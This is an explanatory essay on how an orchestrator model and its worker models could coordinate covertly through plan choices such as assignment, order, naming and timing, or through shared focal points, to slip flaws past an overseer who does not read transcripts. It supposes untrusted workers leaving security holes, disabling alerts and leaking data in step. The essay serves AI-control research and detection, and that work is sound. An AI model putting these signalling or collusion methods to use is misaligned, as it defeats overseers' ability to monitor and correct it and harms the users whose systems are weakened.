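# Covert coordination between an orchestrator and its worker models without a message channel

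## Orchestrators, workers and what an overseer sees without transcripts

An orchestrator is a language model that splits a task into parts and assigns them to other models, called workers. AI companies offer this arrangement for jobs that are too big for one model at a time. The orchestrator decides which worker gets which part, which part goes first, what to call each one, and when to start it. Often several choices would serve the task equally well. The security concern is that, if neither the orchestrator nor its workers are known to be trustworthy, the orchestrator might use these choices to pass information to a worker without sending anything that looks like a message. This is called covert coordination without a message channel.

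The people and programs responsible for such a system are its overseer. An overseer could look for covert coordination in the transcripts, the full records of what each model read, reasoned, wrote and did. Very often nobody reads them, so the overseer has to work from the results and the plan. The plan is the orchestrator's structured output, which consists of the subtasks, their names, order and dependencies, and the worker assigned to each.

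In this setting, the overseer calls a model trusted if it is confident that the model will not work against it, usually because the model is weaker, and untrusted if it lacks that confidence. The label reflects the overseer's evidence, so an untrusted model may still be well behaved.

### How one deployed system runs

In late May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added a feature called dynamic workflows to its programming tool, Claude Code. The feature lets Claude act as the orchestrator for up to 1,000 workers in a single run. *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, the manual for the feature, describes the sequence of steps.

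A person states the task, and Claude writes its plan as a JavaScript program. One command starts a single worker, another starts one worker for every item on a list, and a third starts a batch of workers and waits for all of them. Claude can also use the program to set which model each worker runs on and whether a worker gets its own copy of the code, according to Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026). Unless something else sets the model, a worker runs on the same one as the orchestrator, so an overseer who can't vouch for the orchestrator can't vouch for that worker either.

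Claude Code may then show the person an approval prompt that lists the planned phases and offers the whole program to read. In manual mode, the prompt appears before every run, unless the person has turned it off for a workflow they use repeatedly. In automatic mode, it appears only at the first launch. It never appears if the person has chosen to bypass permissions or if another program started Claude Code, though in the second case the ordinary permission rules still apply to the launch.

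Ordinary software then executes the plan in the background, with up to 16 workers active at a time by default. Each worker starts fresh and sees none of the conversation between the person and Claude. It reads files, runs commands, makes its changes and returns a result, which the program stores in its variables. Claude receives only the final answer. For the product's built-in research workflow, Anthropic tells users they will "get one report at the end instead of a turn-by-turn transcript".

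The largest example Anthropic gives is the port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* says that Jarred Sumner used one workflow to work out how the data structures should carry over and a second to write each new file, with hundreds of workers in parallel and two reviewers per file. A third loop repaired the build and the tests until both ran clean. The port came to about 750,000 lines, took eleven days from first commit to merge and passed 99.8% of the existing tests. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, and the port was not yet in production at the time of writing, but it gives an idea of how much work now happens between one human instruction and the next.

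Other systems besides Claude Code use this pattern. Anthropic uses the term "orchestrator-worker pattern" for its Research system, where a lead agent delegates to specialised workers in parallel. OpenAI describes much the same sequence for its programming tool Codex, which starts workers when a user asks for them, waits for all the results and returns one consolidated response.

### Why transcripts go unread

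The simplest reason is volume. Claude Code shows a warning when a run schedules more than 25 workers or when its projected total passes 1.5 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 75 hours to read 1.5 million tokens. The true figure is probably lower, because a token count can include text that a model rereads at each step. But this estimate covers only one run at the token threshold, and a run can grow past that because the warning doesn't stop it.

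The overseer could have another model do the reading, but would have to pay for the extra tokens. A trusted reader is usually a weaker model, which may miss what a stronger one has done. A reader as strong as the workers is probably untrusted too, so it would also need oversight.

Confidentiality also matters, because transcripts contain source code, customer data and whatever employees typed. Anthropic lets an organisation track usage, costs and tool activity across all its staff, with data ranging from counts of tokens and tool decisions to a structured record for each prompt and tool result. But Spencer Niemi notes in a guide for the software company Elastic that this reporting is off until somebody turns it on, and that it then redacts prompts and tool arguments by default. An organisation that keeps the default redaction learns which model ran, what it cost, how long it took and whether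 each tool call succeeded, but not the content of the exchanges.

Records may not be very reliable even when somebody has time to read them. Claude Code keeps each worker's transcript in a separate file and deletes it after 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. A file on the machine where the agents work is only as reliable as the barrier that stops them editing it. Summaries are less reliable still. Anthropic warns developers that the main agent may summarise a worker's report in its own response, so a person who reads that response gets one model's account of another model's report. The reasoning a model writes down also may not be the reasoning that led to its actions.

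The transcripts do exist in this system, and a user can open any worker in the progress view to see its prompt, recent tool calls and result. The assumption that nobody reads them is based on people's limited time. It would be a strange assumption for five workers, but it is close to how anyone would behave with five hundred.

Without transcripts, the overseer still has four kinds of evidence, and every later argument depends on them. The first is the plan, which Claude Code saves to a file at every run, so an engineer can compare it with the plan from an earlier run. The second is the assignments, including each subtask's description and label. The third is a record of which model each worker ran on, when it started and how many tokens it used. The fourth is the results, although they run to 750,000 lines, which is more than the overseer can realistically review in full.

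In Claude Code, Anthropic blocks the plan from reading the clock or drawing random numbers, so that a relaunched run repeats the same calls. If a feature of the plan looks arbitrary, an overseer can therefore infer that the model wrote it or somebody passed it in as an input. Timing is harder to interpret because the orchestrator doesn't control all of it. When several similar workers are due to start together, the software holds all but the first for up to five seconds to save on processing.

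### A migration in six subtasks

In the example used below, a company is moving its online shop from an old database to a new one. The orchestrator splits the job into six subtasks, three for the part of the shop that handles orders and three for the part that handles customers. In each part, the first subtask is to define the new tables, the second is to rewrite the code that uses them, and the third is to convert the tests and compare the new behaviour with the old. Each of three workers gets two subtasks.

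| Subtask | Work | Must wait for | Worker |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| O1 | Define the new tables for orders | nothing | 1 |
| O2 | Rewrite the orders code | O1 | 3 |
| O3 | Convert and run the orders tests | O2 | 2 |
| C1 | Define the new tables for customers | nothing | 2 |
| C2 | Rewrite the customers code | C1 | 1 |
| C3 | Convert and run the customers tests | C2 | 3 |

All six subtasks touch the same codebase, so the company runs them one at a time. The orchestrator and the three workers are instances of the same untrusted model. Each description contains everything its subtask requires, so having done an earlier subtask doesn't help a worker do a later one better.

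Wu and Lu (2026), in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, give a compact notation for such plans. Their orchestration starts from a graph without loops, whose points are the subtasks (the set $S$) and whose arrows are the dependencies between them (the set $E$). Each subtask $s$ has three entries: $o_s$ is the way workers handle it (for example, one worker alone or several in debate), $n_s$ is the number of workers, and $B_s$ is the team assigned to it. In the migration, $S$ has six members and $E$ has four: O1 before O2, O2 before O3, and the same for the customers chain. Every subtask goes to a single worker, so each $n_s$ is 1.

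The task settles only some of this. O2 must come after O1, but the task doesn't require O1 to come before C1, or worker 1 to do O1 when worker 2 would do it just as well. A choice among plans that serve the task equally well is a free choice, meaning that the task does not explain which option the orchestrator picked. The task constrains an orchestrator least in names, starting times and any order beyond the dependencies, none of which Wu and Lu's notation can record. For the migration, the number of equally good plans can be counted exactly.

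Training doesn't necessarily determine which of several equally good plans an orchestrator chooses. Wu and Lu describe Conductor, an orchestrator trained with reinforcement learning (learning from reward) to write subtasks and assign them to workers. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, so it discouraged bad plans but gave the model no reason to prefer one of two plans that led to equally correct answers. Any habits the model has in choosing between such plans come from something other than the reward.

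Real plans are rarely this simple. One worker may have a smaller memory, or an engineer may prefer to see the orders code first. To call a choice free, an overseer has to decide how small a difference in speed or quality to ignore. A stricter overseer will count fewer choices as free.

### What "without a message channel" rules out

Here, "without a message channel" means that the orchestrator sends a worker nothing except the assignment, and that the assignment reads as ordinary work. The assignment includes everything the worker can notice about it: the description, the label, the time it arrives and its place among the worker's other assignments. Some communication therefore remains, since every task description is a message.

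In Claude Code, the first condition is close to the default for ordinary workers. The main agent sends a worker only the text of the prompt. The worker also starts with some standard material, such as the project's standing instructions and a snapshot of recent code changes. That material doesn't violate the condition as long as the orchestrator didn't write it to communicate with the worker.

Several features of the same product break the condition, though. A worker that Anthropic calls a fork inherits the entire conversation so far, and recent versions let Claude start forks without any special configuration. Some workers have a tool for sending messages and, when other agents in the session have names, receive a list of those they can write to. In a mode called agent teams, each agent has a mailbox, teammates write to each other directly, and they can share a task list from which they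 claim work. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes the mode as experimental and off by default. When it is on, a worker can become a teammate just because Claude decides to name it, even if the user neither asked for a team nor confirmed one. An overseer who relies on there being no message channel therefore needs to check the settings first, because a system can acquire one by accident.

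The migration also moves files from one subtask to the next, because the worker on O2 needs the tables from O1. These files are results, and the overseer can inspect them. A worker might hide something inside one, but that is a separate problem.

The second condition is a matter of judgement. "Ordinary" means roughly that a competent engineer who read the assignment would find nothing to question. A description that told worker 3 to leave a hole in the orders code would fail this condition, because any overseer who read the plan would see the instruction.

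*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem and distinguishes two kinds of passive monitor. One can observe every channel between the agents, and the other can also inspect each agent's internal state and simulate what the agent would do. An overseer who sees plans and results but not transcripts is close to the first kind. This overseer sees everything sent to a worker and everything the worker returns, but not how the worker interpreted what it received.

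### Three cases that can look the same from outside

Suppose the migration goes wrong in a way that seems to need more than one participant. People tend to use the word "collusion" for three quite different explanations of such a failure.

The workers may not know they are contributing to any harm. For example, an orchestrator could leak customer addresses by asking one worker for a nightly copy of the customers table and another for a connection that lets an outside delivery firm collect files. Shops need both. Each worker does an honest job and coordinates with nobody, and the harm appears only when their work is combined. This may well be the easiest of the three for an untrusted orchestrator, because it requires no cooperation from the workers. It is also the one an overseer can detect from the plan itself, by reading the subtasks together and asking what they add up to.

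Alternatively, the agents may have made matching choices without exchanging information, which is called tacit convergence. Two workers that both need a folder for temporary files will probably both call it "tmp". In the worrying version, two untrusted workers are each willing to weaken the shop's security only in the same place as the other. Both pick the oldest module because it stands out, which makes it a focal point. Motwani and colleagues distinguish an agent's local knowledge, which comes from the text it is given, from its global knowledge, which is stored in the network's trained parameters. Instances of one model share all their global knowledge, so they can make matching choices without any guidance from the plan.

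The best-known example outside language models comes from Calvano and colleagues, whom Motwani and colleagues cite. Calvano's team found that programs trained by Q-learning, a method of trial, error and reward, can learn to collude without an explicit communication channel. The example is imperfect because those programs set prices in a simulated market and could see what their rivals had charged, so some information did pass between them openly, through the market.

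The remaining case is covert signalling. Worker 1 has two subtasks, O1 and C2, which the orchestrator can put in either order without breaking a dependency. Suppose the worker does both properly when O1 comes first, but leaves out a security check when C2 comes first. The subtask descriptions are word for word the same in both plans. The orchestrator's choice of order is then a covert signal, because it conveys information to the worker for a purpose hidden from the overseer.

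Signalling fits Motwani and colleagues' idea of secret collusion, in which agents communicate through hidden channels that look harmless. The unwitting workers fall outside it because they communicate nothing. The account doesn't require a wish to deceive, since they argue that secret collusion can arise simply because training pushed the agents towards a badly specified goal. It would help an overseer to define a signal by its effects, as Motwani and colleagues do, because it can measure effects.

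### Would an equally good plan have made a difference?

There is a fairly simple way to tell signalling from the other two. Take the plan that the orchestrator sent and ask whether the worker would have acted differently had an equally good plan arrived instead. If $p$ and $p'$ are two plans that serve the task equally well, and $B$ is what the worker does, the question is whether

$$P(B \mid p) \neq P(B \mid p')$$

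in some respect that the difference between the plans doesn't call for. A worker that receives C2 first will of course finish C2 first. It has no business leaving out a check.

The unwitting workers pass this test. Swapping the workers, renaming their subtasks and running the customers chain before the orders chain doesn't remove the nightly copy or the outside connection, because the harm was in the descriptions. Tacit convergence also passes, because the two workers would have picked the oldest module under any plan. Only behavior that depends on a signal disappears or changes when the free choice changes.

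An overseer that isn't reading transcripts can run the test as an experiment, because it needs only results. In Claude Code, an engineer can open the saved plan, change the order or the labels and run it again, preferably as a new run, since relaunching an old one brings back saved results for some of the workers. Repetition is the expensive part, and it is necessary because language models vary from run to run, so one pair of runs proves nothing. Suppose a worker leaves a certain flaw in 1% of runs under one plan and in 5% under another. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the overseer needs close to 300 runs of each plan. The overseer also has to know which flaw to look for, and the worker must not be able to tell the experiment from real work.

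A positive result isn't proof of a signal either, because order can affect a model's behavior for ordinary reasons. In explaining why it built workflows, Anthropic says that Claude tends to declare long jobs finished early and to lose track of its original instructions as a session goes on. A worker that does C2 second may skip a check only because C2 came late in a long session. To attribute the skipped check to a signal, the overseer also has to establish whether the orchestrator's choice of order depended on a hidden message. Motwani and colleagues define the requirement for a hidden channel as $I(m; \hat{m}) > 0$, where $m$ is the secret content, $\hat{m}$ is the receiver's guess at it, and $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much the guess reveals about the content. The order conveys nothing if the orchestrator always sends O1 first, whatever the secret content, or if the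 worker ignores the order.

An untrusted worker might take the label "final" as permission to cut corners when the orchestrator writes "final" out of habit. The test would come out positive because the worker's behaviour changes with a label the orchestrator is free to choose, even though the orchestrator isn't telling it anything. The overseer would still want to fix this, and it would do so as it would for a real signal, by taking the choice of labels away from the orchestrator.

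Shared mistakes are harder to judge by eye. For example, workers 1 and 3 each rewrite some code that handles dates, and both get the time zones wrong in exactly the same way. They are instances of one model with the same blind spots, so they would have made this mistake under any other plan too. The test therefore rules out signalling, although the matching errors look like coordination to a person comparing the results. The shared mistake is still a problem if an overseer is counting on one instance to catch the errors of another. Assigning two reviewers to each file, as in the Bun port, provides less protection when both are the same model than when they are independent.

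The test is hardest to apply to a worker that infers a harmful purpose from an honest description. Suppose worker 2 is told to copy the customers table to an outside server every night. It concludes that somebody is taking the data, and it helps by turning off the alert that would have reported the transfer. Information clearly reached the worker and changed what it did, but it is unclear whether the orchestrator signaled.

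Whether the wording was a covert signal depends on what else the orchestrator could have written. If the subtask can't be done without saying where the copy goes, every equally good plan includes that information, and the worker would have drawn the same conclusion from any of them. The orchestrator then had no free choice and sent no covert signal. The worker learned the purpose from text the overseer could also read, and the overseer's mistake was to approve it. But if the usual wording would not have revealed the purpose, and the orchestrator added a detail the job didn't need, that detail was a free choice and, by the same test, a covert signal. The answer therefore depends on which plans count as equally good. This is much harder to settle for wording than for the order of six subtasks, because there are endless ways to describe the same piece of work.

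## Coordinating by focal points

Two workers that both pick the oldest module have coordinated without receiving anything from the orchestrator. If untrusted models could do this reliably, they could still act together after an overseer removed every free choice from the plan. Experimenters have measured how often separate agents make the same choice, first with people and more recently with language models.

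### Schelling's question and the experiments on people

The economist Thomas Schelling described focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked a group of students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York City if the two couldn't talk beforehand. Any time and place would work as long as both chose it, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The students chose it because they expected the other person to think of it too, and to be reasoning the same way. An option chosen for this reason is called a focal point, or Schelling point.

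In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) give a simpler case, in which two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. If both chose at random, they would win 1% of the time. Each of the 100 matching pairs is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own number, so standard theory gives no reason to expect one pair over another. Yet people often converge on 1, 50 or 100. What makes an option stand out may have nothing to do with its merits, and Schelling argued that players who need a signal can't be choosy about its source.

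Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, studied pure coordination games, where every match pays both players the same, and found that players could match far more often than chance using only the labels on the options. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, investigated how players do this. Participants in Amsterdam answered 14 multiple-choice questions, and participants in Nottingham answered a different 14, under three instructions. They were asked to "pick" an answer, to "guess" what a randomly paired participant would choose, or to "coordinate" by giving the same answer as a partner who was trying to do the same.

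The three instructions help distinguish two explanations. In cognitive hierarchy theory, people go along with whatever they think would occur to others without much thought. In team reasoning, they ask which rule would serve the pair best if both followed it. One Nottingham question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Going along with the obvious choice leads to Florida, which most people chose. Team reasoning might lead to Ontario, the only option outside the United States, even if neither person would have thought of it first. One of the two experiments supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory, so people seem to use both.

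### Measuring agreement

Bardsley and colleagues scored agreement with the coordination index, which is the probability that two agents drawn at random from a group chose the same option. If $n$ agents choose among $m$ options, and $m_j$ of them choose option $j$, then

$$CI=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}, \qquad NCI = m \cdot CI$$

The normalised index, $NCI$, corrects for the fact that matching by luck is easier when there are fewer options.

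Suppose ten agents choose among four options and split 7, 2, 1 and 0. The group of seven makes 7 × 6 = 42 ordered matching pairs, the group of two makes 2, and the agent on its own makes none. That gives 44 matching pairs out of 10 × 9 = 90, or an index of 0.49. Multiplying by four, the number of options, gives a normalised value of 1.96. Random choice gives about 1 however many options there are, so these agents match roughly twice as often as they would by chance. If all ten agreed, the value would be 4.

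By this measure, people barely beat chance when they simply pick (1.12 in Amsterdam and 1.20 in Nottingham). They do much better when they try to coordinate (1.85 and 2.18). On a question with five options, 2.18 means two people match about 44% of the time.

### How language models compare

Aharon and colleagues gave the same questions to more than 20 language models. Under "guess" and "coordinate", they told each model that its partner was another language model. They ran each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders of the answers. The main analysis pools seven models from 2024 and 2025 whose parameters anyone can download: three versions of Meta's Llama, two of Alibaba's Qwen and two of OpenAI's GPT-oss.

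Under "pick", the pooled models agreed with each other much more than people did. Their lead shrank under "guess" and "coordinate". They still did about as well as people in Amsterdam, but people in Nottingham did clearly better.

Pooling mixes models from three companies, though, and an orchestrator's workers often all run on one model. Agreement rose substantially when Aharon and colleagues looked at one family at a time, because models from one family give less varied answers. These are the average normalised scores with the plain prompt:

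| Experiment | Instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
| :- | :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Amsterdam | pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam | coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham | guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham | coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

In Aharon and colleagues' averages for Nottingham, Llama is ahead of people under both the "guess" and "coordinate" instructions, and Qwen trails only slightly under one of them, although they write that people stay ahead under both even against a single family. Copies of the same model, like the workers in the database migration, would presumably agree more than three different versions of Llama do. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), which tests whether isolated instances of one model can coordinate through clues, also attributes their success to tendencies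 they share from training.

The models did worst on questions where people rely on culture. People trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night from five times of the week, while the models split between two answers. Among five prizes, people chose "win money" and scored 4.33, meaning that 87% of pairs matched. The models most often chose "win chocolate" and scored 2.71. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people trying to guess their partner's answer mostly chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime among them.

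An overseer should probably take the prime number seriously. An engineer searching a codebase for places where two workers might converge will notice what stands out to an engineer, which may not be what stands out to a model. When Aharon and colleagues mixed people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, the "coordinate" score fell by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham compared with people alone. It would be safer to give the worker model the list of modules about 90 times, in shuffled order, and compute the index from its answers. Even that isn't conclusive, since an untrusted model may answer differently when it suspects a test.

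### Habit or expectation?

In Schelling's account, people match because each thinks about what the other will do. The models' scores suggest a simpler process, because most of their agreement was already there when they were asked only to "pick". Changing the instruction from "pick" to "coordinate" raised people's score by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, but it raised Llama's by only 0.22 and 0.29, and Qwen's by 0.15 in both. On the prizes question, the models scored slightly higher under "pick" (2.8) than under "coordinate".

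Some of this agreement comes from a habit of taking the first option, which the models did almost every time on the question with Florida and Ontario. A model that always took the first of five options would score about 1.6 over 90 runs if the three lists began with different options, and a perfect 5 if all the lists were in the same order. A score somewhat above 1 is therefore weak evidence that a model has any sense of what stands out. Two workers that see the same list in the same order may also agree far more than the published averages imply.

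Aharon and colleagues ran GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more reasoning didn't reliably improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote an increasingly elaborate rationale and then took the first option anyway, although the order was random. At other times it chose an option for a reason that few others would find, which doesn't help unless the partner finds the same reason. Told to think about Nottingham's culture, it chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year, and red because it is the club's colour.

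Changing the wording had a much bigger effect. When the researchers told the models that they and their partner were both from Nottingham and should choose accordingly, nearly all of them picked Saturday night, and the score on that question reached 4.74. When the researchers recommended choosing the option most unlike the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, and the score under "pick" was 4.96, or a match in 99% of pairs. But the same recommendation lowered Llama's average in Nottingham under "coordinate" from 2.50 to 2.29, so it only helps where the options include an obvious odd one out.

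An orchestrator could in principle bias its workers in the same way through the task descriptions it writes. The overseer can read those descriptions, and if the task didn't need the biasing sentence, replacing the orchestrator's plan with an equally good one would expose the bias.

### Would focal points be enough?

One could argue from these results that an orchestrator and its workers don't need to communicate at all, provided they share a sense of what stands out, each expects the others to rely on it, and they all want the same outcome.

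The evidence that models share a sense of what stands out is good within one model family and mixed across companies. Aharon and colleagues had two newer models classify maps of 65 searches for missing hikers by whether the hiker was found somewhere that stood out. GPT-5.5 classified 36 of the locations as standing out, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview classified 19. Gemini may only have applied a stricter threshold, but two agents with different thresholds will sometimes choose differently. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026), which examines how shared salience could make a small signal more harmful, calls the assumption of shared salience empirically plausible. It adds that success seems to depend on shared artefacts, repeated interaction and common knowledge.

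Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that focal points usually come from labels that mean something to both parties because of a shared past. Without such labels, agents can use only the structure of the problem to coordinate. Aharon and colleagues show that even players with different ideas of what stands out can choose the same option if it is the only one without another that looks the same to both of them.

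The six subtasks of the migration have no such option. Without names and descriptions, the orders chain and the customers chain would have identical dependencies, with O1 matching C1, O2 matching C2 and O3 matching C3. Two agents could both choose the middle subtask of a chain, but they would pick the same chain only half the time. With the labels in place, either "orders" or "customers" may well stand out.

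The researchers told the models in these experiments that they had a partner, what kind of partner it was and what the reward for matching would be. A worker on the migration sees only its assignment, and may not know whether other workers exist, which model they run on or what they are trying to do. This matters less than it would for people, because copies of one model can make the same choice by default, without expecting anything of each other. But those defaults only cover choices the workers would have made anyway. To treat a feature of its assignment as a signal, a worker has to suppose that the orchestrator meant something by it.

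Among people, focal points lose much of their power once the players' interests diverge even slightly. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) ran games in which two players tried to match on one of two options, and each player did slightly better from a different match. In some of these games, a payoff difference of as little as 2% lowered coordination below the rate expected from random choice.

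Language models may be more accommodating. Aharon and colleagues tested them on the Bargaining Table, a game in which two players privately assign every disc on a board to one player or the other. If they agree about a disc, the player it is assigned to gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. With five discs there are 32 ways to agree completely, some better for one player and some for the other. Two people together earned about 51 points, while a person and a language model earned about 61. A fixed rule of giving each disc to the nearer player earned more, 66 or 76 points depending on which side used it. So the models were good at avoiding disputes, although GPT-oss-120B was much better than GPT-oss-20B.

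This evidence does not show that a worker would share a misbehaving orchestrator's goal. The researchers supplied the goal in every game, and a worker on the migration gains nothing by matching another model's choice.

### A private fact needs a signal

If the workers run on the same model, expect each other to act alike, and all want to weaken the shop's security, they can settle on the oldest module without help. But they can't respond to information only the orchestrator has.

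Say the orchestrator learns from its conversation with the engineers that nobody will review the code this week. A worker doesn't see that conversation. If its assignment would have been the same in an ordinary week, nothing it does can depend on the difference. Let $T$ be the fact (review or no review), $W$ everything the worker sees, and $B$ what it does. Since the worker can act only on what it sees and on chance,

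$$I(T;B) \leq I(T;W)$$

where $I$ is again mutual information. If the assignment doesn't vary with $T$, the right side is zero and so is the left. However strong the focal point is, it was just as strong last week.

If the engineers skip the review one week in ten, a worker that always leaves a flaw faces a review nine times out of ten, and one that never does misses the weeks without a review. To do better, the worker needs to know whether that week's review will be skipped, and the orchestrator can tell it only by making some choice differently, which would be a covert signal.

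Workers don't need a signal from the orchestrator, however, when they can all observe the same fact for themselves. If the project's standing instructions mention that reviews stop in August, every worker can read that and they could all start misbehaving then. The overseer would find nothing suspicious in the orchestrator's choices, because the orchestrator wouldn't have signaled anything.

Focal points can still help with signalling by settling in advance what a signal means. Suppose an orchestrator can give a worker two subtasks in either order and uses the order to convey one of two meanings. There are two possible codes, each the reverse of the other. If neither seems more natural, the orchestrator and the worker will use the same code only half the time, so the worker can't rely on the order. With four possible plans and four possible messages, there are 24 codes. A shared sense of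 which code is the obvious one could make up for the lack of a prior agreement, but it would have to be much more dependable than the average scores in the table, which correspond to at most half of all pairs matching on a question with five options.

### Acting together

Some kinds of harm require two parties to act at the same time. In the migration, worker 3 rewrites the orders code and worker 2 tests it. The tests would normally catch a flaw, so worker 3 might be willing to leave one only if worker 2 will leave a matching gap in the tests. Each worker then needs to know that the time has come, that the other knows it, and that the other knows they both know it.

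In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Morris and Shin (1996) note in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* that perfect coordination requires common knowledge. Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* how demanding this requirement can be. His example resembles an older puzzle in which two generals can win only if they attack together, but their messengers may not get through.

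Two players can each act or wait. On most days waiting is right for both. On some days each gains $M$ if they act together, a player who waits gets nothing, and a player who acts alone loses $L$, which is more than $M$. Only player 1 learns what kind of day it is. When it is a day for acting together, player 1's computer sends player 2's a message. Player 2's computer confirms it automatically, player 1's confirms the confirmation, and this goes on until a message gets lost, which has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of happening to each message.

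On an ordinary day player 1 waits. If player 2 receives nothing, it is most likely an ordinary day, so player 2 waits as well. Now suppose that player 1 has sent the first message and received no confirmation. Either the message got lost, which has probability $\varepsilon$, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon$. The chance that player 2 never received the message is

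$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon}=\frac{1}{2-\varepsilon}>\frac{1}{2}$$

Player 2 is therefore probably waiting. If player 1 acted, it would risk $L$ for a less than even chance of the smaller sum $M$, so it waits too. A player 2 who received the first message and heard nothing after confirming it faces the same calculation one step later, and also waits. The argument repeats for any number of messages, so neither player will act even if a hundred arrive.

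This gives an overseer only limited reassurance. Covert signals are rarely as dependable as email, but most agents don't need perfect certainty. Economists have a weaker standard called common *p*-belief, which requires each person to be at least *p* sure of the fact, at least *p* sure that the others are that sure of it, and so on without end. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, shows that seemingly similar definitions of this kind lead to very different notions. A long exchange of confirmations fails the standard for any *p* above one half, because whoever is still waiting for a reply thinks their last message probably got lost, so the hundred messages were never close to common knowledge in the sense that matters for acting.

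Removing the confirmations makes coordination easier. Let player 1 send one message and let player 2 be unable to answer. Player 2 acts if the message arrives. Player 1 knows that it arrives with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and acting is worthwhile if

$$(1-\varepsilon)M-\varepsilon L>0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \varepsilon<\frac{M}{M+L}$$

If players lose twice as much by acting alone as they gain by acting together, they can coordinate as long as fewer than a third of messages fail. This applies to an orchestrator and a worker that can't write back, so Rubinstein's result protects an overseer less than it first seems to.

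An orchestrator can also mediate between two workers. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* adds a mediator to Rubinstein's game, so that both players learn about the day in the same way. They can then choose the riskier, more rewarding action if the failure rate of messages is below a limit that depends on the payoffs. If the orchestrator signals separately to workers 2 and 3, and each signal fails independently with probability $\varepsilon$, a worker that gets its signal faces the same inequality as player 1 did.

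A covert signal can fail because a worker doesn't notice it or reads it with the wrong code. An overseer can make such failures more common. It can also get better at catching a worker that misbehaves alone, which raises $L$ and so lowers the failure rate the workers can tolerate. If a worker loses 19 times as much by acting alone as it gains by acting together, waiting is the better choice at any failure rate above 5%.

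## How much information a plan can carry

To signal to a worker that nobody will review the code this week, an orchestrator needs two assignments that the worker can distinguish. It needs eight to convey one of eight messages. The number of equally good plans therefore limits how much the orchestrator can signal, and an overseer can often count those plans without knowing how the models would use them.

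Information is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among $N$ options conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so the maximum is 1 bit for two options, 3 for eight and about 10 for a thousand. The bits from independent choices add, because the total number of combinations is the product of the numbers of options.

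An orchestrator can vary a plan in four main ways:

| Choice | What one worker observes | What the task fixes | What stays free |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Assignment | Its own subtasks, but not who has the rest | Skills, permissions and workloads | Which of several equally able workers gets a subtask |
| Structure and order | The size of its own pieces, which came first, and the state of the shared code | The dependencies | Where to divide the work, and any order the dependencies allow |
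| Naming | Its own labels and descriptions | The meaning | The wording |
| Timing | When each of its subtasks starts | No start before the subtasks it depends on are finished | Any pause that costs nothing |

### Assignment

In the database migration, each of three workers gets two of the six subtasks. Worker 1 can get any of 15 pairs, worker 2 can get any of 6 pairs from the remaining four subtasks, and worker 3 gets the last two. The orchestrator can therefore choose among 15 × 6 = 90 assignments, which is about 6.5 bits.

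Each worker knows its own two subtasks but not who has the other four, so it can distinguish only 15 cases, or 3.9 bits. The whole plan carries only 6.5 bits, so the orchestrator can't send each of the three workers an independent 3.9-bit message. If worker 1 gets O1 and C2, for example, no other worker can have them.

These numbers depend on the rule that each worker gets two subtasks. Without it, each subtask could go to any of the three workers, giving 3⁶ = 729 possible assignments (9.5 bits), and worker 1 could receive any of 64 sets of subtasks (6 bits), including none at all. Further restrictions lower the numbers. If only worker 2 has permission to run tests, it must get O3 and C3, so receiving them gives it no information. The other two workers can split the remaining four subtasks in 6 ways, which is 2.6 bits.

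The amount of information a worker receives also depends on what it remembers. In Claude Code, an ordinary worker starts fresh, so if a new instance handles each subtask, it sees one subtask out of six (2.6 bits) and can't compare it with an earlier one. But the main agent can also resume a finished worker, which keeps its full history and can see both of its subtasks together. Developers can also define several types of worker, each with its own instructions. If two types would do a subtask equally well, the orchestrator's choice between them carries one more bit, because the worker can tell from its instructions which type was picked.

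### Structure and order

If the six subtasks had no dependencies, the orchestrator could put them in 6! = 720 orders, or 9.5 bits. In the migration, though, O1, O2 and O3 must come in that sequence, and so must C1, C2 and C3. The orchestrator can only decide which three of the six positions go to the orders chain:

$$\frac{6!}{3!\,3!}=20$$

That is 4.3 bits, less than half of what the unordered subtasks would allow.

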